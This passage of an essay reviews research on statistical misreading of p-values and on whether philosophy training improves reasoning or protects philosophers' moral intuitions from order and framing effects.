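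McShane and Gal argue that the problem is researchers' habit of thinking about significance as soon as they see a p-value. One might object that this is a trick question, and that the researchers assumed nobody would ask them whether 8.2 is more than 7.5. McShane and Gal reply that asking whether a p-value of 0.27 is significant would be just as trivial.

Undergraduates without statistical training made fewer of these errors, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the linguistics blog post *A weapon of math destruction* (2017). This is weaker evidence against training than it looks, because the undergraduates differed from journal authors in many other ways, and a number can't mislead someone who doesn't understand it. The undergraduates would probably do worse where the observed difference was only noise. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of four infants out of five preferring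 the same toy, which many psychologists would find persuasive until they worked out that chance produces a split at least that uneven three times in eight. Tversky and Kahneman valued significance tests because the tests protect science from researchers who trust small samples.

McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, found that statisticians make the same errors. A reader of Gelman's blog (2017) quotes one of their questions, in which 52 per cent of patients recover on Drug A and 44 per cent on Drug B, with p = 0.025. Respondents are asked which drug they would take to maximize their chance of recovery if there were no earlier studies. Drug A is the better choice, and would be even if p were 0.27. At that p-value, the odds that A is really better would exceed six to one if every size of difference in either direction was equally plausible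 beforehand. A more sceptical starting point lowers those odds, but they stay above even unless there is some reason to favour B.

### The replies to McShane and Gal

The journal printed replies by Don Berry, by William Briggs, by Eric Laber and Kerby Shedden, and by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. Briggs wanted to ban p-values. According to *P-value* (2018), he proposed that researchers instead report the probability that a hypothesis is true, given the data and what they believed beforehand.

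Gelman and Carlin (2017), in *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem*, doubt that replacing the p-value with another statistic would help. People use a confidence interval as a significance test by checking whether it includes zero, and they can turn Briggs's kind of probability into a yes or no as well. Gelman and Carlin also don't think clearer teaching would be enough, because the profession has been "teaching the wrong thing all too well". Its textbooks are full of success stories in which a significant result reveals the truth. They think the underlying problem is that researchers want more certainty than their data can provide, and they recommend refusing to give yes-or-no conclusions that the evidence doesn't justify.

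Mayo and Hand later defended significance tests in *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022). They blame misuse rather than the tests themselves, and argue that a claim hasn't been tested unless some possible results would count against it. This is a good reason to decide in advance what would count as failure, but it doesn't justify treating p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 as opposite findings. If statisticians do that too, more of the usual instruction is unlikely to stop it.

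### Calculation in place of intuition

Tversky and Kahneman were unsure that teaching could correct people's intuitions about samples. They advised researchers to calculate power before every study and to report confidence intervals. This advice became more urgent during the replication crisis of the 2010s, when many published findings failed to reappear in new studies. Guidelines for pre-registration, in which researchers file a plan before collecting data, began to recommend power analyses, as did some review boards. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues found that such recommendations produced more power analyses but no larger samples (*Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses*, 2020).

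A likely reason is that researchers have to guess the effect size before they can calculate the sample size. For 80 per cent power, they need 64 subjects per group if they expect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, 105 for 0.39, and 394 for 0.2. An optimistic guess therefore still leads to a sample that is too small. Published results encourage such guesses, because significant findings are more likely to be published and small studies reach significance only when the observed effect is large. The 2016 survey paper recommends trying a range of effect sizes, especially small ones.

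Statistical calculation can also become a ritual. *Surrogate Science* (Gigerenzer and Marewski, 2015) describes a student who found exactly the same average in two groups and still tested whether they differed. It also describes a manuscript that reported 57 subjects, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 47.3 to 66.7 subjects.

It is harder to say whether intuition has improved since the reforms, because the power surveys date from 2013 and 2015, when the reforms were only beginning. Teachers still have to correct the old misreadings. In slides from August 2026, for example, the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance warned against taking a p-value for the probability that a difference arose by chance (ACTA, 2026).

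Understanding p-values doesn't always change what researchers do with them. *How feasible is it to abandon statistical significance?* (2020) reports a survey of researchers who had signed a call to abandon statistical significance. Most of them interpreted p-values correctly, but only about a quarter were fully convinced that they would never use statistical significance again, and 42 per cent were neutral or expected to use it. The survey didn't ask why, and the answer may have more to do with what journals accept than with how the researchers reason.

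## Philosophy majors compared with other students

Philosophy students spend much of their time analysing arguments, so if practice at reasoning improves reasoning in general, theirs should improve. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the existing evidence and added their own. They found that people who had studied philosophy were on average better at logic, more reflective and more open-minded than people who had not, but there was little evidence that studying philosophy was the cause.

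### Reflection scores in the first week

Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed data that the philosopher Nick Byrd had collected from 678 adults, many of whom he recruited through philosophy blogs. Participants had answered the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, and 14 similar questions. At every level of education below a doctorate or professional degree, those who had studied philosophy scored much higher than those who had not. Philosophers with doctorates did no better than doctors, lawyers and others with comparable degrees, but both groups got nearly everything right, so the test was too easy to separate them.

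To see whether the gap exists before any training, Prinzing and Vazquez gave a four-question version of the test to 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. One question asks how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. The answer is 8, but 7 is tempting. The students gave more correct answers than any group of American adults who had taken the test in an earlier study, including those with graduate degrees.

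Prinzing and Vazquez conclude that philosophers' lead in reflection comes mainly or entirely from selection. They did not test first-years taking other subjects, so Chapel Hill students in general may share part of the philosophy students' advantage. But a week of philosophy is very unlikely to have produced that advantage.

On a questionnaire about open-mindedness, however, the first-week students scored about the same as everyone else, so the greater open-mindedness of people with philosophy degrees could have developed later. Studying philosophy may have caused it, but this result doesn't show that it did.

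### Critical-thinking courses and philosophy for children

In 2007 Claudia Álvarez Ortiz pooled 52 studies and did not find that philosophy courses improve critical thinking more than other courses do. She did find substantially larger gains from argument mapping, in which students diagram how the claims in an argument support one another.

Prinzing and Vazquez describe two later studies of argument mapping. In one, students on a philosophy course built around the technique improved more on logic puzzles than students who had wanted to take the course but could not enrol. This comparison is better than most because both groups were interested in the course. In the other, students who began with weak critical-thinking skills seemed to benefit, while those who began with strong ones got worse. Regression to the mean could explain some of that pattern. Students usually make argument maps in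 groups, and people reason better in groups, so group work may also explain some of the gains.

Researchers have studied the effects of teaching philosophy more thoroughly in primary schools than in universities. The best-known programme is Philosophy for Children. Early reviews of small studies reported small to medium gains in academic ability, and a 2015 study of more than 2,000 British pupils found small gains in reading, mathematics and reasoning. Critics criticised that study's statistics. A larger, more rigorous trial published in 2021 found no significant effects, and it should carry more weight because its purpose was to check the earlier result.

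The most encouraging study in the review followed 137 students on an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students through a semester. Kerem Oktar and colleagues (2023) asked both groups about 12 moral controversies, such as whether it is permissible to eat meat. The ethics students changed their views more, and said at the end that they relied less on intuition and more on analysis. Prinzing and Vazquez examined other answers from the same students and found that the ethics students' preference for deliberation had grown, but they had not become more open-minded about evidence. An ethics course presumably also teaches students that analysis is the respectable answer, so some of the change may be in how they describe their thinking rather than in how they think.

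### SAT scores before college, GRE and LSAT scores after

American philosophy departments have long advertised their graduates' high scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school, and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Quillette's *Study Philosophy to Improve Your Thinking* (2017) likened this to selling a product for memory and dementia without convincing evidence that it works. The scores do little to show whether studying philosophy improves reasoning or stronger students choose to study it. Before college, students who intend to major in philosophy or religious studies already rank seventh out of 38 groups on the reading and writing part of the SAT.

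Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to account for such differences. They used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students filled in one survey when they arrived and another at the end of their final year.

Each result uses only part of the sample. Students reported their SAT scores on arrival, but the GRE and LSAT scores come only from those who graduated between 1994 and 2004, and few undergraduates take either test. A different set of 122,352 students, who graduated in 2010 or later, answered two questionnaires. In one, Habits of Mind, they reported how often in the past year they had done things like ask questions in class or support their opinions with a logical argument. In the other, Pluralistic Orientation, they rated qualities such as their tolerance and openness to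 challenge.

The table's middle column shows the selection effect, as the increase in the odds of majoring in philosophy for each standard-deviation increase in a student's score on entry. The last column shows the difference that remained between philosophy majors and all other students at the end of college, after adjustment for SAT scores or, on the questionnaires, for first-year answers to the same questionnaire.

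| Measure | Selection into philosophy | Philosophy majors' adjusted lead |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 57% higher odds (SAT Verbal) | 33 points on the GRE, 573 against 540 (0.48 standard deviations) |
| Quantitative reasoning | No significant effect (SAT Math) | No significant difference on the GRE |
| Logical reasoning | No test on entry | About 2 points on the LSAT, 157 against 155 (0.35) |
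| Habits of Mind | 34% higher odds | 0.24 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | 13% higher odds | 0.21 |

Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on the GRE Verbal and the LSAT, and 30th on the GRE Quantitative. Among 62 majors, it ranked first on Habits of Mind and sixth on Pluralistic Orientation. These rankings are less reliable than the comparison with all other students combined. A commenter on *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that pharmacy majors ranked second on the LSAT with a very wide margin of error.

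A difference of 33 points equals 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points, but across everyone who took the test it was well over 100. The 69 points probably describe the spread among students with similar SAT scores. Measured against the spread among all test-takers, the lead would be nearer 0.3 standard deviations.

### How adjusting for a baseline works

Suppose that philosophy majors average 600 on the SAT Verbal and other students 550, and that four years later they average 630 and 550 on the GRE. The philosophy majors' lead has grown from 50 points to 80. To adjust for the baseline, a researcher measures how much better students with higher SAT scores do on the GRE than others in the same major. If a 50-point lead on the SAT usually becomes a 50-point lead on the GRE, selection accounts for 50 of the 80 points, and the other 30 may be due to studying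 philosophy.

But SAT scores partly reflect luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep. Suppose luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores within each major. Students who scored 50 points above their classmates were then, on average, a little lucky, and four years later they lead by only 40. The researcher therefore subtracts 40 points from the philosophers' lead of 80 and credits philosophy with the other 40, although its real effect is still 30. Luck averages out over many students, so the philosophers' true advantage on entry was the full 50 points, and the adjustment leaves 10 points of the selection effect in place.

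Luck of this kind probably can't explain the whole result. Odds that rise by 57 per cent per standard deviation imply that philosophy majors entered college roughly 0.45 standard deviations ahead on the SAT Verbal, or about 50 points, as in the example. If luck made up a fifth of the variation in SAT scores, it would account for about 10 of the 33 points.

A bigger problem is that the SAT may not measure what draws people to philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that it has no section on logical reasoning, whereas the LSAT is mostly a logic test. If students who already enjoy logic puzzles choose philosophy, adjusting for SAT scores will miss much of their advantage. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest giving students the same reasoning test at the start and end of college. They also got similar results when they repeated their analysis with a method that accounts for family income, parents'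 education, politics and several other characteristics. Those characteristics are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but an unmeasured talent for logic still could.

### Two analyses of the same questionnaires

The questionnaires do have a baseline on the same scale, but their results can depend a lot on the method. *The impact of philosophy education on intellectual traits*, Prinzing and Vazquez's October 2024 report to the American Philosophical Association, compared how much philosophy majors and other students had changed, using the students who graduated from 2010 onwards. On Habits of Mind, philosophy majors rose by 0.42 standard deviations and other students by 0.30, a difference of 0.12. On Pluralistic Orientation, philosophy majors gained no more than other students. Yet the 2025 article reports adjusted leads of 0.24 and 0.21 on these measures.

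The two methods can disagree even when every calculation is correct, a problem statisticians call Lord's paradox. Suppose philosophy majors start 0.3 standard deviations ahead of other students and finish 0.3 ahead, so their relative gain is zero. If a first-year lead of 0.3 usually shrinks to 0.15 by the final year, adjusting for first-year scores subtracts only 0.15 and leaves a difference of 0.15 in the philosophy majors' favor.

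Which method is better depends on what would have happened without philosophy. If the lead would have shrunk, then keeping it is an achievement. If it reflected a lasting difference in personality, it would have persisted anyway. The second seems more likely for something like tolerance, so the questionnaires provide little evidence that philosophy makes people more open-minded. (The two papers list slightly different questions and may scale the differences differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable.)

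Even the extra gain on Habits of Mind need not reflect better thinking. In a comment on Daily Nous' *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy*, Justin Fisher pointed out that much of it came from a few questions. Philosophy majors kept asking questions in class and revised their papers more often, while other students came to do both less. Philosophy majors also fell behind in looking up scientific articles. Students whose degrees consist of essays will revise more papers than students whose degrees consist of problem sets.

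Other readers objected that students who choose philosophy might have improved more whatever they studied, and the report's figures make this harder to dismiss. Of the 1,623 students who completed a philosophy major, only 165 had planned to when they arrived. The rest chose it later, perhaps because they had developed a taste for argument by then, which a survey on arrival can't measure. Also, 71 per cent of the philosophy majors had a second major, which may explain some of their improvement.

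### Who takes the tests, and what they measure

Only some graduates take the GRE or LSAT. If the best philosophy students take them while average students in other subjects do too, philosophy majors will look better than they are. Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether high SAT scores predicted taking the tests more strongly among philosophy majors than among others, and found no evidence that they did. This is reassuring, but their main analysis had already adjusted for SAT scores, so the greater concern is that philosophy majors who take the tests differ in ways the SAT doesn't measure, such as how long they prepare. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, so many may have been planning on law school for years.

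Students also reported their own test scores. Chris Surprenant, a professor at the University of New Orleans quoted in Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, said students often lie about their academic performance, but he saw no reason to think philosophy students do so more than others. Even if they don't, inaccurate SAT scores make the baseline noisier, so controlling for it removes less of the selection effect.

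Self-reports are weaker evidence on the questionnaires, because there is no true score to check the answers against. Philosophy students learn that they are supposed to welcome objections and give arguments, and may describe themselves that way. Prinzing and Vazquez accept that people flatter themselves, but argue that the tests are immune to this and the questionnaires cover dispositions the tests miss, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. This argument would be more persuasive if the questionnaire results depended less on the method of analysis.

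The GRE Verbal and the LSAT also resemble philosophy coursework, which consists largely of reading difficult prose and working out which claims follow from others. Prinzing and Vazquez chose these tests partly because they measure what philosophy is supposed to teach. The resemblance makes it more plausible that studying philosophy has a real effect, but it also suggests that the effect is narrow. A narrow effect would fit Lehman and colleagues' finding that graduate students improved most at the kinds of reasoning used in their own subjects. It would also fit the lack of any lead on the GRE Quantitative, which counts against the idea that philosophy majors simply try harder at tests or become better at taking them.

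One commenter on Daily Nous wrote that economists no longer take adjusting for a baseline seriously as a way to establish causes, because students in different majors can differ in things like how hard they tried on the SAT. Michael Prinzing replied to another sceptic that having data from both ends of college allows more than a simple comparison of groups. Both points are fair, since the study gives much better evidence about causes than a ranking of raw scores but much weaker evidence than an experiment.

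Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* that the American Philosophical Association paid for the research. The association also published it in its own journal, which Surprenant thought the worst place to publish if the aim was to persuade sceptics. In their favour, Vazquez and Prinzing had earlier reported in the same journal that the evidence was inconclusive.

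In the discussion on Daily Nous, David Wallace proposed a randomized experiment on a single course. A university could offer students perhaps $1,000 to register, so that it had at least twice as many applicants as places, then admit students by lottery and test all the applicants afterwards. To test the effect of the whole major, he suggested paying likely philosophy students perhaps $50,000 each to accept a coin toss, with the losers promising never to take another philosophy course.

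### A philosophy class designed to reduce bias

Neither the GRE nor the LSAT measures bias. A student can score well on both and still finish a bad film because the ticket was expensive. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) tested for bias directly, comparing 113 students in a philosophy department's critical-thinking class with 284 students taking introductory philosophy or moral problems courses at the same university.

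The critical-thinking class taught five rules, including not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and not to carry on with something because of money already spent. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students had committed to the rule, they practised for the rest of the semester on cases where it was harder to see that it applied. They also learned rhymes, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

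At the start and end of the semester, both groups judged how well some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). In one question, crime in Moldova fell by 3 per cent in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. The table gives the average ratings for weak arguments, so lower ratings are better.

| Error in the argument | Critical-thinking class | Other philosophy classes |
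|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 |
| Counting money already spent | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 |
| Overlooking better alternatives | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 |
| Expecting chance to even out | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 |

The effects on the first four errors ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations. Most students already avoided the fifth, which left little room for improvement. The trained students' ratings of two sound arguments barely changed, so they had not become suspicious of everything. Sixteen months later, 94 students, 28 of them from the critical-thinking class, answered new questions from Bishop and colleagues. The effects on the four errors were still at least 0.83 standard deviations.

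These are large effects for this kind of training, but the study probably overstates the benefit of the class. Students chose their own courses, one of the researchers taught the critical-thinking class, and each test had only one question per error. The later test also used the same format, which may have reminded students of what they had learned. It is unknown whether they use the rules when nobody gives them a list of facts and a conclusion.

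The students in the other philosophy classes, who were not taught the rules, did not improve on any of the five over the semester. Their results therefore provide no evidence that practice with philosophical arguments, without lessons on particular errors, reduces bias. A full major might still help, since it involves much more study than one semester.

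## Professional philosophers judging moral dilemmas

Professional philosophers have far more practice at analysing arguments than undergraduates, and many also use their own first reactions as evidence. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) give the example of a doctor who could save five patients in need of transplants by killing one healthy patient and using his organs. Most people immediately judge this to be wrong. Some versions of act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, seem to imply that the doctor should kill him. Philosophers therefore cite the reaction as evidence against those versions.

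Philosophers call an immediate judgement of this kind an intuition. An intuition is poor evidence if it depends on something irrelevant to the question. In an order effect, for example, people's judgement of a case depends on which case they read before it. In a framing effect, their judgement of the same facts depends on how those facts are worded. By the early 2010s researchers had found both effects in ordinary people's moral judgements.

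According to the expertise defence, such errors do not discredit the intuitions of trained philosophers. As Rini notes in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, nobody distrusts mathematicians because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series. Philosophers may likewise have learned to spot ambiguities in a case and to tell which details matter. Tobia and colleagues point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, not merely different. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues doubt this, because philosophers seldom get the kind of feedback that teaches people good intuitions in other fields. The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, but they agree that philosophers should be tested to find out.

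### Two trolley cases in different orders

Most of the tests use the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but not to push the man.

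Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to philosophers with graduate degrees, people with advanced degrees in other subjects and people with no advanced degree. The table shows the percentage of each group who rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced degree | 53% | 68% |
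| Advanced degree in another subject | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. The effect was largest for the ethicists, but with only 91 of them, the difference could easily be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar results when they combined the trolley cases with two other kinds of paired cases. One kind compares a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl. The other compares snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one's own.

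The trolley effect arises because opinions about Push are firmer than opinions about Switch. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to judge flipping the switch harshly too, presumably to be consistent, but those who have just approved of flipping the switch rarely go on to approve of pushing the man.

Reading Push first might reasonably change how someone judges Switch, because it could draw attention to the fact that Switch also involves killing a person who was in no danger. But a philosopher who has taught both cases for years should already have thought of that, whichever case comes first in a questionnaire.

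### Fifteen seconds to reflect

Three years later the same researchers looked for conditions under which philosophers would resist the effect. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 per cent of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a variant called Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

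Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others.

On average, respondents rated flipping the switch slightly good (3.2) when Switch came first and slightly bad (4.2) when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Order changed the average rating for Push much less, from 5.5 to 5.2, or 0.18 standard deviations.

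The order of the cases affected philosophers' ratings as much as other people's, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between the groups. There was weak evidence that order had less effect on whether philosophers rated the two cases the same, but this could have been chance (p = 0.08). Instructions to reflect made people less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of those who did not receive them), but did not reduce the effect of order.

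Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked the philosophers about their background. 77 per cent knew the trolley problem and the main principle philosophers use to explain it, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about it before the study, and 20 per cent claimed expertise in it. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of all other philosophers.

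The difference between ethicists and other philosophers narrowly missed significance and was one of many comparisons, so it does not establish that ethicists are worse. The subgroups were also small, with only about 100 philosophers claiming expertise on the trolley problem, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of expertise. A benefit large enough to remove the effect is much less plausible, given the ethicists' shift of 30 percentage points.

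### Saving 200 people or letting 600 die

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the "Asian disease" problem in 1981 to show that choices can depend on wording. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, an unusual disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a 1/4 probability of saving all 800 and a 3/4 probability of saving nobody. Program B also saves 200 people on average (1/4 × 800), so the programs differ only in risk.

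Other respondents read about the same two programs, described in terms of deaths. Under Program A, 600 people will die. Under Program B, there is a 1/4 probability that nobody will die and a 3/4 probability that 800 will. Someone could reasonably prefer the certain result or the gamble, but it would be odd for that preference to depend on whether the question describes people saved or deaths.

Yet people tend to answer differently depending on the wording, and philosophers did too. On the first such problem they saw, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about saving people and 79 per cent when it was about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent. Because the wording was assigned at random, the 47-point gap suggests that at least 47 per cent of the philosophers would have answered differently had they seen the other version.

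Everyone next answered a similar problem with the opposite wording. Those who began with the disease, for example, then considered a nuclear accident that threatened 600 people. Answers to the second problem moved towards the choice the first wording had encouraged, so there was an order effect as well as a framing effect. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects showed both effects as strongly as the rest, and so did the 13 per cent who claimed expertise in framing.

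This fits earlier research on other groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 review by Anton Kühberger, which found no significant difference in framing effects between types of participants, and a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the usual answers may be rational. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will. On that reading, Program A is better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem as much as the first, and should have influenced experts less, because they know the numbers are meant to be exact. Neither happened. This is a good reply to Mandel, though it doesn't rule out every other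 defense of the answers.

### Principles that follow the verdicts

The usual justification for treating Push and Switch differently is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's body stops the boxcar, whereas in Switch the rescue would work just as well if the sidetrack were empty.

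*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that the first questionnaire ended by asking about the doctrine itself. Of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push, 62 per cent endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. The difference was larger when the order of the drunk-driver cases had the same influence. The doctrine was endorsed by 70 per cent of philosophers when both orders encouraged them to treat similar cases differently, and by 28 per cent when both encouraged them to treat similar cases alike. Among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

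A change in a principle is more troubling than a change in one verdict, because a principle affects many other cases. Philosophers also apply the Doctrine of the Double Effect to bombing raids that will kill civilians and to painkillers that may shorten a patient's life. Principles are also one of the main ways to correct a stray intuition, but a principle that has changed to match the intuition can't correct it. The philosophers could not have been responding to different information, because they had all read the same cases by the time they reached this question.

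The order of the cases did not influence non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not see its connection with cases they had read much earlier. Philosophers did, and he suggests that they used their skill to find principles that justified verdicts the order had helped produce.

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Jeremy Pierce objected that this treats a respectable method as a fallacy, since some philosophers think people should derive moral principles from their judgements about particular cases. That method depends on the judgements being sound. Schwitzgebel answered that a principle reached this way may be true, but that the philosophers themselves would not accept the order of a questionnaire as a reason to believe it.

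A more serious problem is that the result did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. The margin of error excludes a shift as large as the original 16 points. The later questionnaire differed in several ways. For instance, it put the disease and nuclear problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers who had not heard of the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. Even in the 2012 study, order affected philosophers' answers about the doctrine but not about a principle that distinguishes acts from omissions.

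The 2015 study did find that philosophers' views on a different principle depended on which case they had read. Of those who had read Drop, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. This is weaker evidence of bias than an order effect would be, because Push is an example of face-to-face harm and may have reminded people what is wrong with it. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

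### Personality, point of view and other biases

Philosophers' verdicts might also depend on who is acting. Tobia and colleagues used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers but will free nineteen of them if a visitor shoots the other. The visitor was either "you" or a man called Jim. Of 62 philosophers, 36 per cent of those given the "you" version said they would have an obligation to shoot, while 9 per cent of those given the Jim version said he would. Forty undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19 per cent in the "you" version and 53 per cent in the Jim version saying there was an obligation.

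The same reversal appeared in a trolley case. Among 49 philosophers, 89 per cent thought it permissible to throw the switch themselves and 64 per cent thought it permissible for someone called John. In an earlier study, 65 per cent of undergraduates thought it permissible to do so themselves and 90 per cent thought it permissible for someone else. Tobia and colleagues argue that almost no moral theory permits an act for you alone, so both groups must be responding to something irrelevant.

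The effect is probably not real, though that argument would be sound if it were. The samples were small, and it is hard to see why philosophers would have the opposite bias to students. In a larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann found the effect in neither moral philosophers nor lay people. They also mention another failed replication.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases at once. In the Focus case, a man on a pier can make a loud noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Respondents rated their agreement that he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the version. The wording clearly affected lay people but had no significant effect on philosophers. Both groups showed a significant framing effect on a version of the disease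 problem. Across all five cases, the effect of wording was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not significant.

Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have a real advantage on some cases, particularly Focus. The evidence is weak. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ, and in the discussion below their article, one of them conceded that the Focus result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several biases. He still expected it to replicate. Even if it does, they think it would do little to help defenders of philosophical expertise, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would avoid.

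Research on free will raises a different worry, that philosophical views may depend partly on personality. Compatibilists think that people can be free and morally responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. More extraverted people are slightly more likely to agree. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (2019) combined 25 studies with 2,811 people in total and found an average correlation of 0.19, so extraversion accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

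Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, asked whether expertise removes this association between personality and judgments about free will. They measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free-will debate rather than by people's degrees. People who knew more were less inclined to compatibilism, but personality still predicted their answers after controlling for knowledge.

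This avoids counting someone as an expert on free will because of a doctorate in, say, logic. But the study is correlational, so it can't show that extraversion caused people's views. As Rini points out, a link with personality isn't obviously a distortion either. A warm and sociable person may notice something about responsibility that others miss. An order effect is easier to interpret, because the order in which people read two cases has no bearing on right and wrong.

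Another study tested whether philosophers are better at interpreting the words in a case. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports that Eugen Fischer and colleagues compared philosophers with psychology undergraduates on sentences that use a familiar word in a less usual sense. One reader gave the example "Jack sees the problems behind him", where "sees" means "knows about" but still suggests that the problems are in front of Jack. Philosophers were better at suppressing such inappropriate suggestions, but the suggestions still misled their judgements about as much as the students'.

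### Considered judgements

In reply to the 2012 and 2013 studies, Rini asks why the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments. Philosophers have known these cases for years, so one would expect them to report the opinions they already hold. Order would then make no difference, even if training does not improve intuition. Rini argues that the likely explanations for the effect do not weaken the expertise defence.

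In the 2015 study, philosophers familiar with the trolley problem also showed the order effect, and a forced delay of fifteen seconds did not reduce it. This is some evidence that the effect does not come only from respondents who did not know the cases or rushed through the questionnaire, although fifteen seconds allows far less care than philosophers put into a journal article.

Some philosophers may also have had no settled opinion, or known that their opinion wavered. Rini cites a survey in which only 48 per cent of professional philosophers plainly chose either to switch or not to switch. The rest leaned one way or gave some other answer. She argues that philosophers don't build theories on such reactions. They are supposed to rely on what John Rawls called considered judgements, which are confident and stable. There is some evidence that people can tell which of their judgements are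 stable. Jennifer Cole Wright found in 2010 that order had less influence on non-philosophers' judgements when they felt confident about them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they had a stable opinion, and the results are evidence against Rini's view. Those who said they did showed no smaller an order effect. The test is imperfect because the question came at the end, and people who have just given an answer may easily believe that they always held it. Rini proposes testing the same philosophers twice, recording their confidence and letting them answer "not sure". The 2015 study did none of these things, so philosophers' most confident judgements could still be more reliable than other people's.

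Rini also stresses that order seems to have influenced only a minority of the philosophers, since the largest shift in support for the doctrine was 42 percentage points. But 42 per cent is the minimum proportion affected, because any philosophers whom order pushed in the opposite direction would have cancelled out part of the shift. Rini accepts that an individual philosopher can't tell by introspection whether she was affected.

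Another defence is that philosophers are skilled at argument, not at first reactions. They may have the same unreliable intuitions as everyone else, but be better at comparing them, discarding weak ones and noticing when two conflict. Some evidence supports this. In 1991 Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better than several comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence, although they may have had that ability before their training.

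Questionnaires about single cases can't test this defence, because they don't record what philosophers do with their intuitions over months of writing and criticism. The questions about principles came closest to testing it, but their results conflict. The defence is also a substantial concession, because if philosophers' intuitions are no better than other people's, a valid argument that starts from one of them can still reach a false conclusion.

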